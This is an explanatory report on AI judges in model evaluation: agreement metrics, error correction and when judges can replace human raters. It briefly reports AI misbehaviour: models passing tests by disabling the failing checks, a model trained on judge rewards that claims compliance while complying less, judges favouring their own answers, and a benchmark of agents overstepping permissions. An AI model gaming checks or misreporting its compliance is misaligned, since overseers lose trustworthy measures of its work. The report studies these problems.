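# Using AI Judges in Evaluation: Independence, Calibration and Human Adjudication

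## What an AI judge does and how its verdicts are checked

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. It is also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder. Developers and researchers use AI judges to grade answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), to look for unsafe behavior and to pick the better of two versions of a system. The judge reads a task and the output of the model being tested (the judged model), then returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. To check how reliable these verdicts are, researchers compare them with human labels, which are qualified people's verdicts on the same outputs and can also be wrong.

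### One question and two judges

A user asks a chatbot to recommend a college with open enrollment and regional accreditation. The reply must avoid the words "DuPage" and "Dade" and contain the letter p at least 15 times. Two candidate answers both ask about the user's preferences instead of naming a college. Answer A contains 16 p's and answer B contains 13.

The item comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set for judges that contains 1,147 such pairs. Each pair has a human label and a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. Experts wrote each rubric as a set of yes-or-no checks, working from the question alone so that the answers could not influence them. The college question has six checks. Both answers fail the three that require naming a college, stating its enrollment policy and stating its accreditation, and both pass the check for forbidden words.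 Only A passes the letter count. B also fails a check against bullet points, although the user never asked to avoid them. The expert label favors A.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) gave this pair to two small AI judges whose rubrics both included the letter rule. Their own judge, ReVeR, wrote a short program to count the p's and preferred A in all six runs. The other judge, Rubric-ARM, which only read the answers, preferred B in all six. With the answers in one order, it falsely wrote that only B met the letter rule. With the order reversed, it falsely wrote that both failed and B came closer.

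Rubric-ARM was perfectly consistent here, but wrong every time. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Rerunning a judge shows only whether its verdict is stable. Checking whether the verdict is right requires something outside the judge, in this case a letter count and an expert.

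### Forms of judging

ReVeR scores one answer at a time, while Rubric-ARM compares two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods, as well as grading against a reference answer.

A prompt for scoring a single answer can be very short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample that asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. ReVeR's scoring is more structured. An answer earns one point for each mandatory rule it satisfies, plus a fraction of a point for softer qualities such as coherence. The fraction is always below one, so these qualities cannot make up for a broken rule. Answer A scored 3.10 and answer B 2.00. Scoring answers one at a time gives each its own number, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of answers. But the scores tend to shift when evaluators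 switch to another judge model, and small differences between two good answers can disappear.

Comparing answers is better for detecting small differences, but it requires more judgments. Ten models make 45 pairs to compare on every question, and a hundred make 4,950. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good. For example, one of the two college answers was preferred even though neither recommended a college.

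This trade-off is sharper for law examiners. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which attorneys recovered the order of the answers' quality levels almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely at all when they scored against a rubric. An AI judge built on GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' ordering better when it compared pairs. But examiners owe candidates reasons for their grades, and ranking below another answer explains little. Evaluators can combine the two methods, and the survey cites a judge that compared answers using a rubric and did as well on US exams as ordinary rubric grading.

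A reference answer helps most when the judge may not know the right answer. Zheng's group tested this on ten math questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The wrong answers it was shown had misled it on at least one problem, which it could solve when asked separately.

When an AI judge uses a rubric, its accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. Another RubricBench question is, roughly, what 120,000 will come to in savings after 30 years. The experts preferred an answer that asked for the missing interest rate. The rubric that Rubric-ARM generated called for multiplying an annual amount by the number of years, though the question mentions no annual amount. Using this faulty rubric, its judge chose an answer that assumed 3% interest and miscalculated the total as $336,960.71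 instead of $291,271.50. Across the whole benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured a 27-point gap in accuracy between judging with human-written rubrics and with model-written ones.

### When a program can do the checking

Some outputs need no judge. A script can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key. Unit tests run code on inputs whose correct results are already known. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. These checks take few resources to run and are repeatable, but they test only what someone has built into them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the ten government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models sometimes pass a test by disabling the parts that fail. The guidance reserves AI judges for items whose answers no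 program can verify.

Many tasks combine questions a program can answer, such as how many p's a text contains, with questions it can't, such as whether a recommendation is relevant. To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang recorded how a larger model judged cases. The larger model called a program in 58.9% of them and relied on reading in the rest.

Writing feedback on a student's broken program is a typical open-ended task. There are many ways to do it well, and whether a comment is valid depends on what the student was trying to do. People can judge this, but slowly. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 programs. Specialist subjects also require specialists. Professionals with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience wrote the rubrics for *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark in chemistry, physics, consulting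 and finance. After the rubrics were written, a run of the benchmark using OpenAI's o3 model cost about $12.

### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and experts label 90 answers correct and 10 incorrect. Two AI judges mark the same answers. Judge X accepts all of them, while Judge Y accepts some incorrect answers and rejects some correct ones.

| Human label | X accepts | X rejects | Y accepts | Y rejects |
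|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (90) | 90 | 0 | 81 | 9 |
| Incorrect (10) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. X and Y each match the experts on 90 answers out of 100 (81 + 9 for Y). By this measure they are equally good, even though X gives the same verdict regardless of the answer.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

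κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random at its own overall rates. X accepts 100% of answers and the experts accept 90%, so p_e is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. That equals X's raw agreement, so kappa is zero. Y accepts 82 answers and rejects 18, so p_e is 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.756 and kappa is about 0.59. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

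Two further measures show which kinds of error a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. X has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, while Y has 90% on both. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing judges by Youden's J, a single number that combines the two measures.

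Real judges can behave much like X. Jain and colleagues had 14 models, the newest from 2025, judge feedback on student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would still match the human labels about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, for a raw agreement of roughly 82%. Anyone choosing between these two judges by raw agreement would pick the one that missed three-quarters of the invalid comments.

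Kappa also has a weakness: it falls when one label is much more common than the other, even if the judge is just as accurate on each label. If Y keeps its 90% sensitivity and specificity but the answers split evenly into 50 correct and 50 incorrect, its kappa rises from 0.59 to 0.80. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their permissions, one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but fell just below zero on two other measures, where violations were so rare that a handful of disagreements had a large effect. For the same reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its validation table and reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients.

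A judge can therefore have a low kappa on such a set without guessing, or high raw agreement without being able to spot the rare failures. Judge Y's specificity of 90% is based on only ten incorrect answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Narrowing that range would take more labeled failures rather than a different coefficient.

The human labels also limit what any of these measures can show. On 101 professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), two of the three AI judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, which is modest but close to the experts' kappa with each other, 0.589.

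### Two meanings of "calibration"

When the aim is to correct a judge's scores, calibration means measuring the judge's errors against human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that have both a human label and the judge's verdict. The 100 answers above would serve as one.

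Other researchers use "calibration" to mean a match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, about 80% of the verdicts to which a judge attaches 80% confidence should be right. A clearer name for this is confidence calibration. One common measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Another, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges but did not measure confidence calibration, because most providers do not release the word-by-word probabilities that the calculation needs.

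A judge can be well calibrated in its confidence and still be useless. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and Judge X accepts all 100 with 90% confidence in each verdict. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it misses all 10 wrong answers.

### What rests on the verdict

How good a judge has to be depends on what people do with its verdicts. In development, a team may use them to choose between prompts or to reward a model during training, and one wrong verdict does little harm. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model in training can learn to exploit them. Liu and Wang trained a model using rewards from Rubric-ARM. Afterwards, 56 of its 541 replies on an instruction-following test explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions, up from one before training. The share of prompts on which it did comply, as measured by a strict programmatic check, fell from 72.1%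 to 63.4%.

Errors in the number matter more once somebody publishes it. A measurement-grade result is a number presented as an estimate of a real quantity, with a stated error. Judge Y's count doesn't meet that standard as it stands, because Y passes 82 answers where the experts pass 90. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) lists what to report with such a result, including whether the figure is corrected, how the evaluators built the calibration set, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

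A high-materiality decision is one in which a wrong verdict would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. (This term and "measurement-grade result" are this report's own.) In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI judges assessed chatbots' replies to users who show signs of psychosis, using criteria such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. That may be enough to compare two drafts of a safety prompt, but it is weak support for offering the chatbot to people in crisis, where one missed failure can matter more than the average.

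Evaluators disagree about how far to rely on AI judges. Some think an AI judge can replace human raters, because strong models already agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, as Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. Others, including Lee and colleagues, think a judge's scores become usable once evaluators have measured its errors against human labels and corrected for them. A third group thinks people must give the verdict themselves, even if a machine helps them reach it.

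## The case for letting AI judges replace human raters

People who grade the same answers often disagree, so an AI judge can't match all of them. Supporters of replacement therefore compare the judge with one more human rater. If it agrees with the other raters as closely as that person would, and costs far less, there is little reason to hire the person.

### The MT-Bench study

This argument goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as a chat assistant. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers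 in pairs, picking the better one or calling a tie. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agreed 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time and two people agreed 82% of the time without ties, compared with 66% and 67% with ties included.

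A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if it usually sides with the majority. Suppose that on each question, nine in ten people prefer the same answer. Two people chosen at random then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

Zheng's group concluded that AI judges were "a promising alternative to traditional human evaluations." When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have been human mistakes, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong.

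Agreement rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The 85% average therefore partly reflects easy comparisons, while evaluators mostly need a judge for the hard ones. The average also includes agreement by chance. Kappa corrects for this, and none of the 21 later judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench had a kappa above about 0.51.

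### The alternative annotator test

Two similar percentages on one benchmark don't tell a researcher whether a judge is good enough for another task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 labeled items are usually enough. It works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. On each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the person set aside matches them. For pass-or-fail labels, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
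2. Work out the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as that person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats the person if its own share is higher than the reduced one by more than chance would explain.
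4. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is at least as close as an expert on 80, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. The test subtracts an allowance from the expert's 0.85, and the judge has to beat the result. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's 0.80 is well above the required 0.65 (p < 0.01). With an allowance of 0.1, it is only 0.05 above the required 0.75, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). A judge slightly worse than the expert can therefore pass if the allowance is large enough. The allowance is largest for comparisons with experts, whose time costs the most.

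Calderon's group tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. At least one model passed on eight sets with a plain prompt, and on nine with worked examples in the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark first used to argue for replacement. With a plain prompt, no model beat even one of its three experts. The MT-Bench items had only about two human labels each, so setting one person aside usually left a single label to compare with. Having so few labels makes it hard for any judge to pass, so the result doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts.

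Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color features but had trouble with shape features, such as an irregular border.

Passing the test justifies using the judge on that task instead of hiring another rater like the ones in the test, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, the best possible judge under their test copies the majority vote, including the majority's mistakes. A pass in one subject doesn't justify using the judge in another, so they advise testing each subject separately. They also ask researchers to report how well the human raters agreed with each other, because careless raters are easier to beat.

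The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when crowd workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, typically three, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether disagreement within the panel grows by more than 10%. The study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Letting each judge use the best of several prompts raised this to 47%, but also gave it several chances to pass. The task affected the results most, so they support replacing human raters on particular tasks after a test, not as a general rule.

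### Work scored by experts

Specialist work is a harder case, because an ordinary rater may not know whether an answer is right. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, compared AI judges' scores with expert scores on four benchmarks. Biologists with doctorates had scored two of them, one made up of answers about designing toxin-producing bacteria and the other of AI agents' attempts to order DNA from a supplier. The remaining two contained school essays and chatbots' replies to harmful requests.

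The researchers measured error as the average distance from the expert score, expressed as a percentage of the scale. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when it received the scoring rubric in a single prompt.

| Benchmark | Work scored | GPT-4.1's error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 student essays | 13.4% | Nonexpert people: 15.9% |
| BioTAQ | 48 biology answers | 12.0% | Nonexpert people: 18.7% |
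| HarmBench | 596 replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | Prometheus, an older grading model: 34.6% |
| TwistDNA | 70 attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model: 12.9% |

The study tested five methods on five models, and the single prompt was generally the most accurate. More elaborate methods often did much worse. When a model first rewrote the HarmBench rubric in greater detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. A good result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt tested, and a team that changes either has to check the judge's accuracy again.

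The human comparison was small. Three administrative assistants graded the essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 led the human graders by 3 points on the essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology lead could have been due to chance. They recommend using AI judges to replace or supplement nonexpert graders, and the evidence fits that advice. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can replace a biologist, because the biologists' scores were the answer key. Comparing GPT-4.1 with each biologist separately would have addressed that question, but Dev and colleagues averaged the three biologists' BioTAQ scores.

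### When the human label is wrong

In the comparisons so far, human labels are the standard. Supporters of replacing human raters point out that experts also make mistakes, and that a strong model may now be right where the expert is wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them, but when the researchers went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

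Established benchmarks also contain such errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six of them. Of 308 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol or faults in the benchmarks, the auditors attributed 194 to the question or the reference answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to real mistakes by the model.

Many of the grading errors came from programs that could not recognize a correct answer written in a different form. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the equivalent (√6/18)P. Grading errors made up 88 of 130 apparent failures on the two benchmarks with purely rule-based grading, compared with 7 of 120 on the two graded at least partly by an AI judge. This comparison favors AI judges, but it covers only correct answers marked wrong. For these four benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions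 on which the grader had rejected all the model's attempts, so they could not find wrong answers that it had accepted.

The two studies undermine the use of human labels as a ceiling on accuracy. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time may be wrong on fewer than 10% of the items. But neither study shows that AI judges should have the final word. Chandra and colleagues deliberately avoided an AI judge, which they considered an extra source of error, and compared numerical answers instead. In both studies, people confirmed the mistakes. They used the model's disagreements with the answer key to decide where to look, a method that can't find mistakes the model and the expert share.

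### Cost, speed and repeatability

Dev's group timed the grading of 47 essays. A nonexpert took five hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $300. GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds and cost about $0.19. For the 48 biology answers, a nonexpert took four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. At an online crowd-work platform's rate of about $16 an hour including fees, human grading of the essays would still cost about $80, roughly 420 times as much as GPT-4.1.

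At these prices, $300 buys 47 essay grades from a person or roughly 74,000 from the model. A developer can therefore regrade a whole benchmark after every change to a system, which would be impractical with people. The comparison leaves out the cost of the expert scores needed to check how well the judge grades. The developer has to pay for new expert scores if the task or the judge changes.

A team can also repeat an AI judge's work by running the same model with the same prompt on this year's system and last year's, whereas human raters tire and interpret guidelines differently. Repeatability depends on the model's temperature setting. Earlier studies cited by Norman's group found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness, but as few as 70% at a temperature of one. Even at zero, two of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues'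 audit strongly favored answers in one position, although their verdicts were stable.

### Errors that favor one system

The main objection to replacing human raters is that an AI judge can agree with people as often as another person would and still make all its mistakes in favor of one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, and people prefer each one in 50 of 100 comparisons. Two judges each agree with the human labels on 90 of them. One judge makes five mistakes in each direction and reports a 50–50 draw. The other makes all ten in favor of system A and reports a 60–40 win. Both could pass the alternative annotator test, because it measures how often a judge is close to the other raters but not which system gains from its mistakes. Grading thousands more answers wouldn't correct the bias and would make the false win look more certain.

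People are biased too, so a supporter of replacement can fairly ask why an AI judge should be held to a higher standard. One reason is that the tests compare the judge with one rater at a time, or substitute it for one member of a panel, whereas in practice the judge often decides every verdict. Its leaning then affects the whole result, while the different leanings of fifty-eight people would partly cancel out.

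In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish that judges prefer their own answers. They also found that the judges' overall win rates closely followed the human ones. That is reassuring when models are as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, but a bias of a few points can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

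Supporters can answer by checking whether the judge leans toward one system. Evaluators take a sample of comparisons with human labels and subtract each system's win rate under the human labels from its win rate under the judge. In the example above, evaluators with 100 labels would estimate the second judge's leaning toward system A at 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16, which is enough to show that the win was false. But if the judge still disagreed with people on a tenth of the comparisons and leaned by only 3 points, they would need more than 400 labels to distinguish that leaning from zero. They would also need new labels for each new system, because a judge that treated the old ones evenly may still favor the new one.

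## The case for correcting AI judges with human labels

Evaluators who know how far a judge leans toward one system can subtract that bias from its result and keep using the judge. Supporters of correction apply this idea to all of a judge's errors. They treat the judge like a medical screening test, which is useful despite its mistakes as long as someone has measured how often they occur. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting AI search engines to cite a website, accepts a judge only as "a measured instrument."

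According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either take the judge's verdicts as true or rely on informal fixes, such as running several prompts and combining the answers.

### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its July 2026 guidance, asks evaluators to validate an AI judge against human judgments on a representative sample of outputs. It calls this one of the most important procedural changes in moving from human to automated grading. It asks for the same validation of AI tools that scan transcripts for cheating. The Network also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and a correction method called prediction-powered inference. It doesn't specify how many labels are enough or how many errors are too many, so a team could claim to follow the guidance after labeling only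 20 outputs.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a document about automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The document is a draft, and its adoption is voluntary. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The Network still linked to the draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

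### From the reported rate to the true one

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the values that Lee and colleagues use in their main example. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. The judge accepts 270 of the 300 correct answers, but also 210 of the 700 incorrect ones. It therefore marks 480 answers as correct, which gives an estimated accuracy of 48% when the true accuracy is 30%.

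Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity and p for the share that the judge accepts. Then

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts incorrect answers that slip through. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

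With the numbers above, θ is (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, which is 0.30. The denominator is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For Judge Y in the earlier table, the formula gives (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, which equals the experts' 90%. Judge X accepted everything, so its J is zero and no formula can determine the true rate from its verdicts.

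The judge's errors also shrink the gaps between models. By the same equation, a second model that is right 40% of the time gets a reported score of 54%, so a true lead of 10 points becomes a reported lead of 6. Every gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, because J is 0.6. Reported scores are too high for models with true scores below 75% and too low for those above it, so a model that is right 90% of the time gets only 84%.

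Lee and colleagues tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a tenth of the votes to measure its errors and the rest to check the result. They repeated this with 100 random splits. For all six models tested, the correction reduced the average error in the win rate nearly to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were wide, extending about 9 to 13 points either side of the estimate.

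### The price in precision

Those intervals are wide because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty:

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. For the judge in the example, with 1,000 scored answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected score is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 12 points either side. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, which is the uncertainty about how often the judge marks incorrect answers as correct.

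Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited answers, the interval is still about 11 points either side. The evaluators would then know the judge's 48% acceptance rate exactly, but 100 incorrect examples leave its specificity anywhere from about 61% to 79%, and only more human labels can narrow that range. A reported 48% would mean a true score of 18% if the specificity is 61%, or 39% if it is 79%.

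The 200 labels would have given a more precise estimate without the judge. If people had labeled 200 random answers from the model and counted the correct ones, the interval would have extended about 6 points either side of the estimate. About 56 labels used this way would match the precision of the corrected judge.

A better judge can reverse this result. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, able to score unlimited answers, can be more precise than direct human labeling only if both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge is more precise for models whose true score is between about 17% and 83%. Judge Y has 90% sensitivity and specificity, but the model it scored was right 90% of the time, so counting human labels would still have been more precise.

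In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) checked how often current models meet such conditions. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the answer key standing in for human labels. The comparison favored the judges because it assumed unlimited scoring and the best possible division of labels between correct and incorrect answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

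The correction worked best when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Direct labeling would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the correction did. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as direct labeling. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been right almost as often as Claude.

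Savings also depend on what the judge costs to run. For the six favorable pairings, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before the judge saves money, and the results ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Even the least favorable of the six could save money when experts provide the labels, but if labels are cheap, there would be little reason to use a judge in several of them.

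### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference approaches the problem from the other side. It starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a widely used version, which for a pass rate takes this form:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p_new − p_labeled)

Ȳ is the share of labeled answers that people marked correct. The judge accepts a share p_labeled of those same answers and a share p_new of a larger set without labels. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count.

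Suppose people label 200 answers and mark 32% correct. The judge accepts 50% of the same 200 answers and 48% of the unlabeled ones. It is far too lenient, but equally so on both sets, so subtracting one acceptance rate from the other cancels the leniency. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the labeled answers were, by chance, slightly better than the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate moves by half that difference, from 32% to 31%.

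When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is one, the method is the original prediction-powered inference, which applies the judge's difference in full. PPI++ sets λ to the value that minimizes the variance, about 0.5 for the judge in this example. If a judge can't tell correct from incorrect answers, λ falls toward zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction lacks this protection. It divides by J, so a J of 0.1 magnifies every error in the inputs tenfold.

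This is why *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) recommends the method even for models whose errors nobody understands well. The intervals stay valid when the predictions are poor, although they become wider. According to *PPI++*, tuning λ is essentially never worse than using the labels alone, but that guarantee applies to large samples. Choi and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that choosing λ adds uncertainty when there are few labels.

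The gain is modest for a mediocre judge. If people label 200 answers drawn at random from 1,000, the labels alone give an interval of about 6.4 points either side of the estimate. Using PPI++ to combine the labels with the example judge's verdicts narrows this to about 5.5 points. That is still much narrower than the 12 points from the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same judge and the same number of labels.

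The two methods also differ in which labeled answers they can use. PPI++ needs labeled answers that resemble the ones under test, which in practice means new labels for each model. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use answers from an older model, even one with very different accuracy, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true score of the test answers was 50%, while that of the calibration answers ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two scores differed. The simulation assumed, but did not test, that a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another.

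### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators often collect some human labels, check that the judge agrees with them and then discard them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping the labels in the final estimate and planning in advance how many to collect, as researchers plan the number of participants in a clinical trial. The judge rates every output, and then people rate a subsample in which each output had a known chance of selection. Evaluators use the judge's ratings to predict the missing human ratings, and correct those predictions using the outputs that have both. Because the evaluators set the selection chances, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

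Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge. With N judged outputs and a share π of them rated by people, Kim's design reaches the same precision when

1/n* ≈ (1/N)·[1 + ((1 − π)/π)·(1 − ρ²)]

The quantity ρ² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. As N grows, the number of human ratings needed falls toward n*(1 − ρ²). If ρ² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 outputs, a study that would need 200 human ratings without the judge would need only 65. With unlimited judging, it would still need 60. Halving the number of human ratings requires a ρ² of at least 0.5. For the example judge, ρ² is only about 0.3 when the model is right 30% of the time, so using the judge can reduce 200 human ratings to about 140 at best.

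Scoring more outputs with the AI judge therefore helps mainly when the judge is already good. In a study that would need 100 human ratings without the judge, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

People can also concentrate on the kinds of output that the judge handles badly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and judges, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. In a worked example with two groups of 500 outputs, ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The design that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second would give the same precision with about twice as many ratings. But the advantage over sampling both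 groups at the same rate is small. In Kim's comparisons it reached 12.9% when the judge was strong on one group and almost useless on the other, and barely exceeded 2% when the groups were more alike.

All these calculations need a value for ρ² before the study starts, and that value has to come from a pilot. If the pilot estimate is too high, the judge will look better than it is and the evaluators will collect too few human ratings.

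The potential saving in human labels is smallest for the models developers most want to evaluate. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

Suppose a model and an AI judge each answer 1,000 questions that have only two possible answers, and each gets 900 right. The judge accepts the model's answer if it matches the judge's own. In the most favorable case, they never make the same mistake, so every answer the judge accepts is correct. They then disagree on 200 questions, and the model is right on 100 of them, so half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

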